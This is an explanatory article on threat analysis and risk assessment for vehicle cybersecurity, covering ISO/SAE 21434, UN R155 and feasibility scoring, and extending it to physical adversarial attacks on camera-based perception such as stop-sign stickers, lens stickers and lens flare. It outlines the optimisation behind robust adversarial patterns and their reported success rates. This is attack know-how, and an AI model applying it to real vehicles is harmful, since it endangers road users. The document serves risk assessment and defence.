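# Threat analysis and risk assessment for vehicle cybersecurity, and its extension to adversarial attacks on machine-learning perception

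## Vehicle cybersecurity and machine-learning perception: the background

Carmakers use threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) to work out how someone could attack a vehicle, how much damage would follow and how feasible each attack is. The steps, set out in the 2021 standard ISO/SAE 21434, suit a vehicle made of control units, networks and software. Automated vehicles also depend on neural networks that turn data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a description of the road. An attacker can mislead these neural networks without breaking into the vehicle, for instance by putting stickers on a road sign, and specialists disagree about how a TARA should rate such attacks.

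### Control units, networks and outside connections

Small embedded computers called electronic control units (ECUs) run nearly everything in a modern car. In a conventional design, each ECU has a single job, such as braking, steering or infotainment. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a car usually has about 100 of them. The units exchange messages over shared wiring. According to *Software-Defined Vehicle Ecosystems in Transformation* (2026), most vehicles use a Controller Area Network (CAN) for the drivetrain and safety systems, and Local Interconnect Networks (LIN) between neighbouring units. CAN is a legacy system with low data rates and limited security. Sghaier and colleagues cite a Toyota RAV4 that thieves stole in 2022 by attacking its CAN bus through a JBL speaker.

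Carmakers are moving away from this layout. In the zonal architecture that *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026) describes, sensors and other hardware connect to a zone controller for their part of the car, and the zone controllers connect to a central computer by Ethernet. When the car brakes, the zone controller sends readings from nearby sensors to the central computer, which calculates the braking force and returns a command for the zone controller to apply the brakes. The central computer can also run the AI models. Centralising saves wiring and makes updates easier, but many functions then share software, so a single weakness can expose several of them. *Lightweight Zero Trust via Automotive SDN* (2026) reports that the current method of authenticating the car's internal messages needs more configuration with every signal it covers, and is close to the limit of what carmakers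 can maintain by hand.

A telematics unit links the car to the manufacturer's servers, which deliver software updates over the air. Radio links to other vehicles, roadside equipment and pedestrians' phones are collectively called V2X, "vehicle to everything". The threat list in *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the cybersecurity rule of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), also covers remote keys, charging equipment, USB ports and the diagnostic socket. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, trace the present discipline to researchers' remote compromise of production vehicles. After that, cybersecurity became an engineering concern throughout the vehicle's life.

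### From sensing to control

Engineers usually describe automated driving as a pipeline of perception, planning and control. Perception finds vehicles, pedestrians, lanes and signs in the sensor data. Planning chooses a path and a speed. Control turns the plan into commands for steering, brakes and motor. Developers break each stage into smaller tasks and build a separate model for each, usually with machine learning, according to *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report by Dede, Naydenov and colleagues from two European Union bodies.

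When a car approaches a stop sign, the camera captures an image, perception detects the sign, planning sets a stop at the line, and control applies the brakes. Planning gets its information about the road only through perception. If perception misidentifies the stop sign as a speed-limit sign, the car may drive through even though planning and control are working correctly. Whether it does depends on what other information the system uses, such as a map, other sensors or earlier video frames.

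Perception also differs from the rest of the car's software in how it is developed. The model learns the rules for recognising a stop sign implicitly, from the statistics of a large collection of labelled images, instead of having a programmer write them. Dede and colleagues see this as an opening for attackers, on top of the ordinary weaknesses of digital systems. False information can reach the model as light through the camera lens, and authenticating network messages will not stop it.

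### Levels of automation

How much a perception error matters depends on who else is watching the road. The usual scale of driving automation comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), first issued in 2014. A technically equivalent edition, iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, assigns the roles as follows.

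| SAE level | What the system does | Who takes over when it cannot continue |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | No sustained driving, though it may warn or brake in an emergency | The driver drives throughout |
| 1, driver assistance | Steering or speed | The driver, who supervises |
| 2, partial automation | Steering and speed | The driver, who supervises |
| 3, conditional automation | All of the driving, under set conditions | A user who must respond to a request |
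| 4, high automation | All of the driving, under set conditions | The system |
| 5, full automation | All of the driving, everywhere | The system |

A Level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it asks the user to take over. At Levels 4 and 5, the system itself must be able to bring the vehicle to a stable stop, which the taxonomy calls a minimal risk condition.

At Level 2, a driver who sees a stop sign can brake even if the software misclassifies it. At Level 4, nobody in the car is responsible for doing so. The system's fallback may not fill this gap, because it responds to a system failure or to leaving the conditions the system was designed for. A model that labels a stop sign as a speed limit with high confidence indicates neither. An inattentive driver still counts as the driver under the level definitions, so Level 2 offers less protection in practice than the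 driver's assigned role implies.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model give a wrong output. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes the use of such inputs against a trained model as an evasion attack. Poisoning attacks instead corrupt the model during training.

Finding an adversarial example is an optimisation problem. Let $f_\theta$ be a trained classifier with parameters $\theta$, let $x$ be an image of a stop sign, and let $y^{*}$ be the label the attacker wants, here "Speed Limit 45". The attacker searches for the change $\delta$ that solves

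$$\min_{\delta}\; \lambda\,\lVert\delta\rVert_p + J\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y^{*}\big)$$

The first term is the size of the change, measured by the $p$-norm, which is the sum of the absolute pixel changes for $p=1$ and the Euclidean length for $p=2$. The second, $J$, is a loss function, which is small when the classifier's output for the altered image is close to $y^{*}$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much keeping the change small matters relative to getting the output close to $y^{*}$. Training a classifier uses a similar method, but the developer adjusts $\theta$ to get the right labels for fixed images, whereas the attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and adjusts the image until the classifier gives a wrong label.

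An attacker who alters a digital image can make the change too faint for a person to notice. Altering a real sign is harder, because a faint change disappears in printing or in the camera, the sign's apparent size and angle shift as the car approaches, and the attacker cannot alter the background. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, accounted for these difficulties when optimising the change. They confined it to parts of the sign's surface, penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and averaged the loss over many views of the sign. The result was a set of black and white stickers that looked like graffiti or abstract art.

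With the most successful sticker design, the classifier labelled a real stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 combinations of distance and angle that the researchers photographed, from 5 to 40 feet. They then filmed the sign with a smartphone fixed to a car as they drove towards it at up to 20 miles per hour. The classifier gave the speed-limit label in 84.8% of the sampled video frames. Without the stickers, it labelled the sign correctly in every frame.

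These success rates were measured on a model, without an automated vehicle. The researchers trained the classifier themselves on 17 common American signs and cropped each picture by hand so the sign filled it. With a rougher, partly random crop, the success rate fell to an average of 70%. Some of the laboratory successes were also narrow. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, for example, the model gave the speed limit a confidence of 0.37 and the stop sign 0.31.

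A car needs a detector, which has to find a sign in a whole scene before it can identify it. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Lu and colleagues tested the same stickers on the leading detectors of the time and failed to fool them. Eykholt and colleagues responded with an improved version that fooled one detector, YOLO. Researchers have since studied other kinds of attack. *Adversarial camera stickers* describes an attack that places a dotted sticker on the camera and leaves the road scene unchanged, and Sghaier and colleagues cite attacks on models that classify lidar data.

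To use the formula, an attacker must be able to compute $f_\theta$ and see how its output responds to each small change. NIST calls this a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model's architecture, training data and settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing of these and may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, perhaps the architecture without the parameters. An attacker who cannot query the target can still build a similar model and develop the attack on that, and the same attack sometimes works on the target. Eykholt and colleagues left open whether their stickers would transfer in this way.

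NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box attacks as a test of the worst case. With enough effort, an attacker on a car can move from black-box to white-box knowledge, because the model sits inside a product that anyone can buy. Breier and Hou consider, among other attackers, an analyst who gets a unit of the same type from the parts market and studies it in a laboratory without a time limit. They add that physical leakage from a chip, such as its power consumption, can expose the parameters of a machine-learning model. White-box knowledge therefore takes time and equipment to obtain, and a TARA has to estimate how much. NIST finds that most defences are supported only by practical experience, with no formal guarantee, and may fail when attackers change technique.

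### Malfunctions, poor performance and attackers

Carmakers analyse danger under three separate standards, according to its cause. Suppose again that a car drives past a stop sign.

A vehicle may behave dangerously because a camera or a control unit has broken down. ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers such faults, and its hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) is used to assess their risk. Engineers rate how severe the injuries could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would matter, and how well a driver could control the vehicle. From these ratings they derive a safety integrity level, from A to D, which determines how rigorous the development must be.

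A vehicle can fail to read a road sign because low sun has washed it out, even though nothing in the vehicle is broken. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the heading "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which deals with harm from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation, and with harm from foreseeable misuse. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives the example of a sensor that cannot detect an obstacle in certain light. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that ISO 21448 explicitly does not treat such weaknesses as faults, because they need different remedies.

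A threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) covers harm that an attacker intends, for example by putting stickers on a road sign. In a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), analysts can use how often a situation arises to estimate risk, because faults are not timed to coincide with it. An attacker can choose when and where to act, such as at the busiest junction in town, so in a TARA analysts instead rate how feasible the attack is, based on the effort it would take.

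The stickered sign fits none of the three perfectly. It resembles a SOTIF problem because every part of the car works as built and the stickers exploit a limit on the classifier's performance. But a person causes the failure deliberately, without altering anything in the vehicle.

### Where TARA came from

The procedure predates the standard. *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues* (2025) credits the EVITA project (E-safety Vehicle Intrusion Protected Applications) with heavily influencing what followed. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023) describe its method in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*. The analyst draws an attack tree, with the attacker's goal at the root and attacks on single components at the leaves. The analyst scores the severity of each outcome from 0 to 4 for safety, money, operation and privacy, and scores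 the feasibility of each attack by the effort it needs. Where safety is at stake, the analyst also rates whether a human driver could still avoid the accident. This rating cannot lower the assessed risk for a driverless vehicle, because there is no driver to intervene.

One of EVITA's attack trees covers the manipulation of speed limits, which is similar to the stop sign example. The attacker wants other cars to slow down, and faking traffic conditions over the radio link scores 5 out of 5 for feasibility. Physically modifying the roadside units fell outside the project's scope.

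EVITA influenced HEAVENS (Healing Vulnerabilities to Enhance Software Security and Safety), a second method for rating threats to vehicles, and SAE J3061, a set of principles and guidance from January 2016 that Dede and colleagues describe as the first standard for automotive cybersecurity. That year, ISO and SAE began joint work on J3061's replacement, ISO/SAE 21434, which they released in August 2021. HEAVENS was later updated to version 2.0 to match the new standard. ISO/SAE 21434 specifies which activities a TARA must include but, as Abouelnaga and Jakobs observe, not how to carry them out. For example, an analyst can choose among several ways of rating feasibility.

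UN Regulation No. 155 gave all this legal force. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the security vendor VicOne, it applies to all new vehicles in the European Union from July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain from June 2026. The manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its cybersecurity management system. For each vehicle type, it must also identify the critical elements and perform an "exhaustive risk assessment" that covers their interactions with each other and with outside systems. The authority must refuse approval if the assessment is missing or omits any threat on the regulation's list. The authority also tests a sample vehicle, focusing on the risks that the manufacturer rated high, so a rating that is too low can lead testers to overlook a real weakness.

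The duty rests on the vehicle manufacturer alone. The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* explains that suppliers cannot obtain this approval, and that the manufacturer has to pass security requirements down to them. These suppliers include whoever supplies the perception model. Most of the industry uses ISO/SAE 21434, but the regulation does not require it. The regulation names the standard only in a footnote, which lists it with ISO 26262 and the forerunner of ISO 21448 as examples of what an authority's staff should know.

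## How a threat analysis and risk assessment is carried out

In a TARA, the analyst rates an attack's impact and feasibility separately, and combines the two ratings into a risk value. The carmaker then decides how to treat the risk. Ebrahimi, Striessnig and colleagues (2022) give this outline in *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles*.

ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), presents the steps in Clause 15 as separate methods and marks each provision as a requirement, a recommendation or a permission. Most of the scales that engineers associate with the standard appear only as examples in its annexes, so two analysts may both comply with it and reach different risk values for the same attack.

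Ghosh (2024), in *Cyber-physical Security Analysis of Teleoperated Autonomous Road Vehicles*, first applied the standard's procedure unmodified to a camera-based object classifier, the part of perception that decides whether a detected object is, for example, a pedestrian or a stop sign. The dissertation later proposes an extra factor for the robustness of the algorithm. Ghosh offers the ratings as illustrations, and a few of them contradict the scale they are based on. Correcting them shows how much one wrong entry can affect the result.

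### The item and its assets

The analyst first defines the item by describing its boundary, functions, components and operating environment. The definition also records assumptions, for example that messages reaching the item are encrypted. It can easily become too detailed, since most vehicles carry tens of thousands of different CAN signals. In *Proposing HEAVENS 2.0*, Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson (2021) advise analysts to follow only the overall flow of data and leave individual signals to the later technical requirements.

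Ghosh's item receives camera images already processed by other software and labels each object on or near the road. At SAE Levels 1 and 2, the labels assist the driver. From Level 3 up, the system uses them to plan and monitor the vehicle's motion.

Next come the assets. ISO/SAE defines an asset as an "object that has value, or contributes to value", and each one has security properties that an attacker could violate. The usual three are confidentiality (outsiders cannot read it), integrity (nobody alters it without permission) and availability (it is there when the system needs it). Ghosh lists seven assets:

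- A.1, camera vision, meaning what the camera sees
- A.2, the raw image that the camera captures
- A.3, the image on its way from the camera
- A.4, the hardware that runs the image processing and the classifier
- A.5, the image-processing code
- A.6, the interface between that code and the classifier
- A.7, the classifier's own code

All seven need integrity and availability. Four of them, A.2 to A.5, also need confidentiality.

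This list omits the training data and the trained parameters. Poisoning the data changes how the classifier behaves without changing its code, and an analyst working from these seven assets could easily overlook such an attack. The stop sign is not an asset either, because the standard applies to a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, and a roadside sign lies outside any item that a carmaker would define. An attack on the sign can enter the analysis only through A.1, by corrupting what the camera captures.

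### Damage scenarios and their impact

For each asset, the analyst writes a damage scenario, which describes what would happen to road users if one of the asset's properties failed. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of the standard's worked example, a headlamp system in Annex H. One asset is the message that makes the power switch turn the lamp on or off. If the message loses its integrity, the lamp may go out while the car is travelling at medium speed at night, and the car may hit a tree.

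The analyst rates the safety, financial, operational and privacy impacts of each damage scenario as negligible, moderate, major or severe. The safety rating must follow the injury classes of ISO 26262, so analysts rate injuries the same way in a TARA and a HARA. Ghosh identified six damage scenarios for the classifier and rated them as follows.

| Damage scenario | Category | Impact |
|---|---|---|
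| D.1 Injury to occupants or other road users | Safety | Severe |
| D.2 Damage to public or personal property | Financial | Major |
| D.3 Breach of traffic rules, for example after misreading a school bus | Financial | Moderate |
| D.4 Disrupted traffic, such as congestion or a diverted convoy | Operational | Severe |
| D.5 Loss of the classifier's intellectual property or performance | Financial | Major |
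| D.6 Sensitive images reach criminals | Privacy | Moderate |

Injury is rated severe because the crash could be fatal. Ghosh rated each scenario only in the category that seemed to be the root cause, whereas the usual practice is to rate every scenario in all four categories. As a result, D.3, which covers traffic violations, is rated only as a moderate financial impact, even though Ghosh's examples include misclassifying an object at a four-way stop or a pedestrian crossing. The possible injuries appear only under D.1, so a reader who looked only at D.3 would badly underestimate the severity of traffic violations.

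For D.5, Ghosh uses the standard's criterion for road users' financial losses, but the manufacturer bears the loss when intellectual property is stolen. According to Lautenbach and colleagues, the standard makes the road user the main stakeholder so that different organisations reach similar results. A company can add categories for its own losses, and D.5 would fit better in one of those.

Sources disagree about whether the four ratings stay separate. Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025), in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, attribute a weighted sum to the standard:

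$$I = 10\,(i_s + i_f) + i_o + i_p$$

Here $i_s$, $i_f$, $i_o$ and $i_p$ are the safety, financial, operational and privacy ratings, each worth 0 for negligible, 1 for moderate, 10 for major or 100 for severe. The analyst converts the total back into a single impact level.

These weights come from the original HEAVENS method, not from ISO/SAE 21434. Lautenbach and colleagues give them as the HEAVENS 1.0 defaults, which count safety and financial impacts ten times as heavily as operational and privacy impacts. They also report that a published draft of the standard required a single impact rating and that a later draft dropped this requirement. This may be why the weighted sum has been mistaken for part of the standard. Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe one rating for each category in the 2021 version, and Ghosh cites the standard as allowing a separate risk value for each impact rating. The standard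 therefore rates the categories separately, and a company that adds the ratings together is applying its own method.

The difference can change the impact rating. HEAVENS 2.0 divides the weighted sum by its highest possible value, which is 2,200 with these weights, and rates the impact as moderate from 0.01, major from 0.05 and severe from 0.45. A scenario whose only impact is a severe operational one has a weighted sum of 100, which gives about 0.045 and a moderate rating. If the only impact is a severe safety one, the sum is 1,000, which gives about 0.455, just above the threshold for severe.

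### Threat scenarios and attack paths

A damage scenario describes the harm, and a threat scenario describes what an attacker does to an asset to cause it. In the headlamp example, the threat scenario is that an attacker fakes the lamp message. A threat scenario can lead to several kinds of damage, and different threat scenarios can lead to the same kind.

Many analysts find the threats using STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist of six threat types, each of which violates a different security property. The first two columns below list the types and properties given by Marques and colleagues, and the last column shows where Ghosh found each type in the classifier.

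| STRIDE type | Property violated | Ghosh's threat scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: posing as something or someone else | Authenticity | 7, one for each asset |
| Tampering: altering data, code or hardware | Integrity | 7, one for each asset |
| Repudiation: denying having done something | Non-repudiation | None |
| Information disclosure: revealing data to outsiders | Confidentiality | 3, for the raw image, the transmitted image and the hardware |
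| Denial of service: making something unavailable | Availability | 6, for every asset except the image-processing code |
| Elevation of privilege: acting without authorisation | Authorisation | None |

Pairing seven assets with six threat types gives 42 possible combinations, of which Ghosh kept 23, numbered T.1 to T.23. Ghosh excluded repudiation and elevation of privilege as irrelevant to these assets. T.1, tampering with camera vision, includes putting a sticker on the camera lens. T.2, spoofing camera vision, includes a remote lens-flare attack, in which light shone at the camera produces false shapes in the image. T.22 is tampering with the classifier's code.

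Ghosh listed the loss of the classifier's intellectual property as damage, but did not mark the classifier's code as confidential or include a threat of its disclosure. Ghosh did mark the image-processing code as confidential, but included no disclosure threat for it either. The hardware has a disclosure threat, though Ghosh links it only to leaked images. The missing threat for the classifier's code matters beyond the manufacturer's trade secrets, because an attacker who copied the model would gain white-box knowledge of it. A checklist like STRIDE helps an analyst only if somebody then checks each property and each kind of damage against the threats.

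STRIDE also identifies only the type of threat, so the analyst still has to find the attack paths, the sequences of actions by which an attacker could carry out each threat scenario. The analyst can work top-down from a threat to the actions that would achieve it, or bottom-up from a known weakness to the threats it could lead to. In the headlamp example, a path starts at a Bluetooth interface and runs through several control units, which the attacker compromises in turn. The path for the sticker has a single step, in which the attacker reaches the car and sticks something on the lens.

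Lautenbach and colleagues recommend attack trees for this work, as in EVITA, but with the damage scenario at the root and the threat scenarios branching off it. Each route from a leaf to the root is an attack path. In their example of a speed limiter for trucks, five paths lead to the same damage scenario, in which the engine slows down before the truck reaches the limit. These paths include physical access to the CAN bus and flashing new software onto the engine's control unit. Analysts can reuse parts of a tree elsewhere, and safety engineers already know a similar diagram, the fault tree. The drawback is the time needed to build paths for every threat scenario.

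### Rating feasibility by attack potential

The analyst now rates how easily an attacker could follow each path. Annex G of the standard offers three example approaches, and the most detailed estimates the attack potential, meaning the resources an attacker needs. This approach comes from ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for evaluating IT security. The analyst scores five factors and adds up the points. Breier and Hou give the point values.

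| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day: 0; up to 1 week: 1; up to 1 month: 4; up to 6 months: 17; more than 6 months: 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; multiple experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the item or component | Public: 0; restricted: 3; confidential: 7; strictly confidential: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10 |
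| Equipment | Standard: 0; specialised: 4; bespoke: 7; multiple bespoke: 9 |

A high sum means a demanding attack and so a low feasibility:

| Sum | Attack feasibility |
|---|---|
| 0–13 | High |
| 14–19 | Medium |
| 20–24 | Low |
| 25 or more | Very low |

Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and applying it. A proficient attacker can mount well-known attacks with existing tools, while an expert can devise new ones. Companies share restricted knowledge with their partners, but only a few individuals hold strictly confidential knowledge. The window of opportunity reflects what access the attacker needs and for how long. An attacker can buy specialised equipment, whereas bespoke equipment has to be specially made.

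Ghosh scored five attack paths in full. The second-to-last column of the table shows the rating for each sum on the Annex G scale, and the last column shows the rating Ghosh listed.

| Attack path | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Sum | By the scale | As listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T.1: sticker on the lens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | High | High |
| T.1: remote "auto-control" attack | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 15 | Medium | High |
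| T.2: remote lens flare | 17 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 34 | Very low | Medium |
| T.22: physical access to the network or a control unit | 4 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 27 | Very low | Very low |
| T.22: malware | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 18 | Medium | Medium |

A layman can put a sticker on a lens in less than a day, with public knowledge and no special equipment. Only the window of opportunity scores above 0, presumably because the attacker has to get to the car. Ghosh describes putting tape on a traffic sign as even easier, with unlimited opportunity, which would bring its total score to 0.

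These scores fit a sticker that obstructs or smudges the view, but not the calculated dots of *Adversarial camera stickers*, at least for the first attacker, who has to compute the pattern. If that took an expert up to a month, the sum would rise from 4 to 14 and the rating would fall to medium. An analyst who lists "sticker on the lens" as an attack should therefore specify the kind of sticker before scoring it.

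Ghosh added up all five sums correctly but misread the scale twice. The remote attack under T.1 scores 15, which means medium feasibility, but Ghosh rated it high. The lens-flare attack scores 34, which means very low feasibility, but Ghosh rated it medium, which requires a score of 19 or less. Half of the 34 points come from elapsed time, because Annex G gives 17 points for up to six months. The older EVITA method gives 10, but the sum would then be 27 and the feasibility still very low.

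A threat scenario with several attack paths usually takes the rating of the easiest one, because an attacker can choose any of them. The standard gives this approach as an example. T.22 is therefore rated medium, since malware can reach the code with moderate effort, even though opening up the car would be harder. The error in T.1 does not affect its overall rating, because the sticker alone makes it high, whatever the rating of the remote attack. T.2 has only one listed path, so the mistake there does affect the scenario's rating.

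The rule applies to alternatives. When an attacker must combine several actions, the attack is only as feasible as the hardest one, so EVITA gives the combination the lowest feasibility among its parts.

### The two shorter approaches

An analyst can also rate feasibility from the attack vector alone, which describes how close the attacker has to be, physically or logically. An attack over a wide network counts as high, one from an adjacent network as medium, one that needs local access as low, and one that needs physical access as very low.

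The remaining approach borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams in many industries use to rate software flaws. It combines the attack vector with three other measures into an exploitability score:

$$E = 8.22 \cdot V \cdot C \cdot P \cdot U$$

$V$ stands for the attack vector, $C$ for the complexity of the attack, $P$ for the privileges that the attacker needs beforehand, and $U$ for whether a user has to do something, such as open a file. Each has a fixed set of weights, which are higher for conditions that make the attack easier. The analyst converts the score into one of the four feasibility ratings. A score of up to 1.05 is rated very low.

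For the sticker on the lens, $V$ is 0.20, the weight for physical access. The other conditions are as easy as they can be: low complexity ($C = 0.77$), no privileges ($P = 0.85$) and no help from a user ($U = 0.85$). The score is

$$E = 8.22 \times 0.20 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 \approx 0.91$$

and the feasibility is very low. As Breier and Hou point out, 0.91 is the highest score that any physical attack can reach. The attack-vector approach gives the same answer without the arithmetic. An attack that rates high by attack potential thus drops to the bottom of the scale under both alternatives, although nothing about the sticker or the car has changed.

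HEAVENS 2.0 adds a shortcut for a first pass, in which analysts rate physical attacks as low and remote ones as high. Lautenbach and colleagues propose it to save work on threats with little impact, and recommend the full rating afterwards for the highest risks. For the classifier, the remote lens flare would rank above the sticker under the shortcut, the opposite of their order by attack-potential sum.

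### From the ratings to a risk value

The standard requires a risk value from 1 to 5 for each threat scenario and lets the company choose a formula or a matrix. Ghosh uses the formula

$$R = 1 + I \times F$$

where $I$ is the impact and $F$ the feasibility of the easiest path. Both use the numbers 0, 1, 1.5 and 2, from negligible to severe for impact and from very low to high for feasibility. The possible results are these.

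| Impact | Very low feasibility (0) | Low (1) | Medium (1.5) | High (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible (0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate (1) | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Major (1.5) | 1 | 2.5 | 3.25 | 4 |
| Severe (2) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The sticker on the lens has high feasibility and can lead to severe injury, so its safety risk is $1 + 2 \times 2 = 5$, the maximum. Ghosh calculates a value for each damage scenario, and the values for T.1 are 5, 4, 3, 5, 4 and 3 for D.1 to D.6. The 3 for D.6, the leak of sensitive images, is hard to believe because a sticker on a lens would not leak images. D.6 gets this score because Ghosh links tampering with any asset to all six kinds of damage.

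For the lens flare, Ghosh's medium rating, which comes from misreading one row, gives a safety risk of $1 + 2 \times 1.5 = 4$, the second highest value on the standard's scale. A sum of 34 should be rated very low, which gives $1 + 2 \times 0 = 1$, the lowest value. With this rating, four of the other five values for T.2 also fall to 1, because the formula multiplies by zero. The fifth, for leaked images, is already 1.

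Using a matrix would make the correction smaller. Breier and Hou report that the standard's example matrix assigns a risk of 2 to a severe impact with very low feasibility. The HEAVENS 2.0 matrix assigns 3 to the same combination, so that a potentially fatal attack is never overlooked just because it is difficult. The same lens flare, with the same impact and feasibility, can therefore have a risk of 1, 2 or 3, depending on the method.

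The formula also has a smaller defect, which is that some combinations produce 2.5 or 3.25 although the standard calls for whole numbers. Ghosh leaves these values unrounded. The row for T.22 contains several of them, and there Ghosh also swapped the impacts of D.2 and D.3, so damage to property scores 2.5 and a traffic violation 3.25 when it should be the other way round. The swap does not affect the row's highest value, which is 4 for injury and for disrupted traffic.

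Some companies want a single risk value for each threat scenario instead of six. Lautenbach and colleagues recommend combining the highest impact with the highest feasibility to avoid underrating the threat. By that rule, T.1 has a risk of 5, as does T.22 under the HEAVENS 2.0 matrix. A single value is easier to act on, but it no longer shows whether the risk is of injury or financial loss.

### Treating the risk

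The carmaker can respond to a risk in four ways. It can avoid the risk by removing the source, for example by leaving out a feature. It can reduce the risk with security measures, which is the most common choice. It can share the risk through insurance or a contract with a supplier. Or it can retain the risk if it judges the risk manageable as it stands. Lautenbach and colleagues suggest that risk values of 1 and 2 are acceptable in most projects, so whether a 2.5 is acceptable could depend on how it is rounded.

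Ghosh selects T.1, T.2 and T.22 for treatment because most of their values lie between 3 and 5. The list describes T.22 as denial of service against camera vision, but that is T.3, and the scores are those for tampering with the classifier's code. Ghosh proposes a more robust machine-learning framework and expects it to reduce the risk of T.1, T.2 and T.3. This could help against a pattern designed to mislead the classifier, but it would do little about a sticker that covers the lens, because the information never reaches the model. The carmaker would need a second sensor or a way to detect the blockage. Malicious changes to the code would require a different measure, such as checking that the software is authentic before it runs.

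Once a carmaker decides to reduce a risk, it writes a cybersecurity goal, a high-level requirement that specifies what to protect but not how. For the truck's speed limiter, one goal is that input signals to the engine's control unit shall be authenticated. Engineers use the goals to develop a cybersecurity concept, which contains detailed requirements for particular components, and later validate the result on the whole vehicle. Ghosh's example ends before this stage, but a goal for T.1 might be that the vehicle shall remain safe when someone has tampered with the camera's view. This is much harder to test than authentication, because a tester cannot try every possible sticker.

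A goal may also carry a cybersecurity assurance level, from CAL1 to CAL4, which sets how rigorous the engineering must be. The standard's example method for choosing the level uses the impact and the attack vector, even if the analyst rated feasibility by another method. According to Breier and Hou, it assigns CAL2 to a physical attack with severe impact, the lowest level available for that severity. The sticker on the lens can therefore have the highest possible risk value but only the second-lowest assurance level.

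For each risk that it shares or retains, the carmaker writes a cybersecurity claim explaining why the risk is acceptable, which assumptions this depends on, and when to review the decision. With its rating corrected, the lens-flare attack would be a candidate for a claim under Ghosh's formula or the standard's example matrix, but not under the HEAVENS 2.0 matrix, where its risk of 3 would still call for action. The claim would list the assumptions that the attack takes an expert up to six months and needs bespoke equipment. If a ready-made device came on the market, those assumptions would no longer hold, and the carmaker would have to rate the attack again.

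## Attacks on perception through the road scene and the sensors

An attacker can carry out an evasion attack on a perception model by changing the scene in front of the car or by interfering with the car's sensors. The goal may be to hide an object, such as a pedestrian, or to make the model detect one that isn't there, such as a parked car in an empty lane. It may also be to make the model misclassify a real object, either as anything else (an untargeted attack) or as one particular thing (a targeted attack). In a TARA, the goal determines the damage scenario. Hiding a car can lead to a collision, while making the model detect a nonexistent one is more likely to cause needless braking.

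Two surveys, both titled *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), cover most of this research. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers and traced how a sensor error could affect the vehicle's motion. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) sorted 48 studies into 20 attack methods. In 41 of those studies, the attacker alters what a sensor takes in.

### Surviving changes of distance, angle and light

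An adversarial example computed for one image usually stops working after a slight rotation or a change in brightness. A sign's apparent size and angle change as the car approaches, so an attacker needs a single pattern that works in nearly all the video frames.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this with a method called expectation over transformation. It extends the optimisation problem for adversarial examples by averaging over a range of viewing conditions:

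$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[J\big(f_\theta(t(x+\delta)),\,y^{*}\big) + \lambda\, d\big(t(x+\delta),\,t(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $t$ is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of scale or extra camera noise, drawn from the distribution $T$. The function $d$ measures how different the altered object looks from the original. At each step, the computer draws a new batch of transformations, runs the model on each transformed image, and adjusts the pattern to improve the average result.

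The researchers tested the method on a 3D-printed turtle with an altered surface pattern, which they photographed 100 times from various viewpoints. An image classifier labelled it a rifle, their randomly chosen target, in 82% of the photographs, gave another wrong label in 16%, and labelled it a turtle in 2%. The attack was less successful on a printed baseball, which the classifier labelled as the target, espresso, in 59% of photographs.

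A pattern that has to work under a wider range of conditions generally needs a larger, more visible alteration. Attackers therefore limit the range to what they expect on the road. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025) allowed for perspective changes of up to 35 degrees but only 6 degrees of rotation, because signs are mounted nearly straight. Simulated transformations can miss effects that matter outdoors. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023), Eykholt and colleagues therefore added real photographs, taken at different distances and in different light, when they designed their stop-sign stickers.

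### Printed patterns on signs

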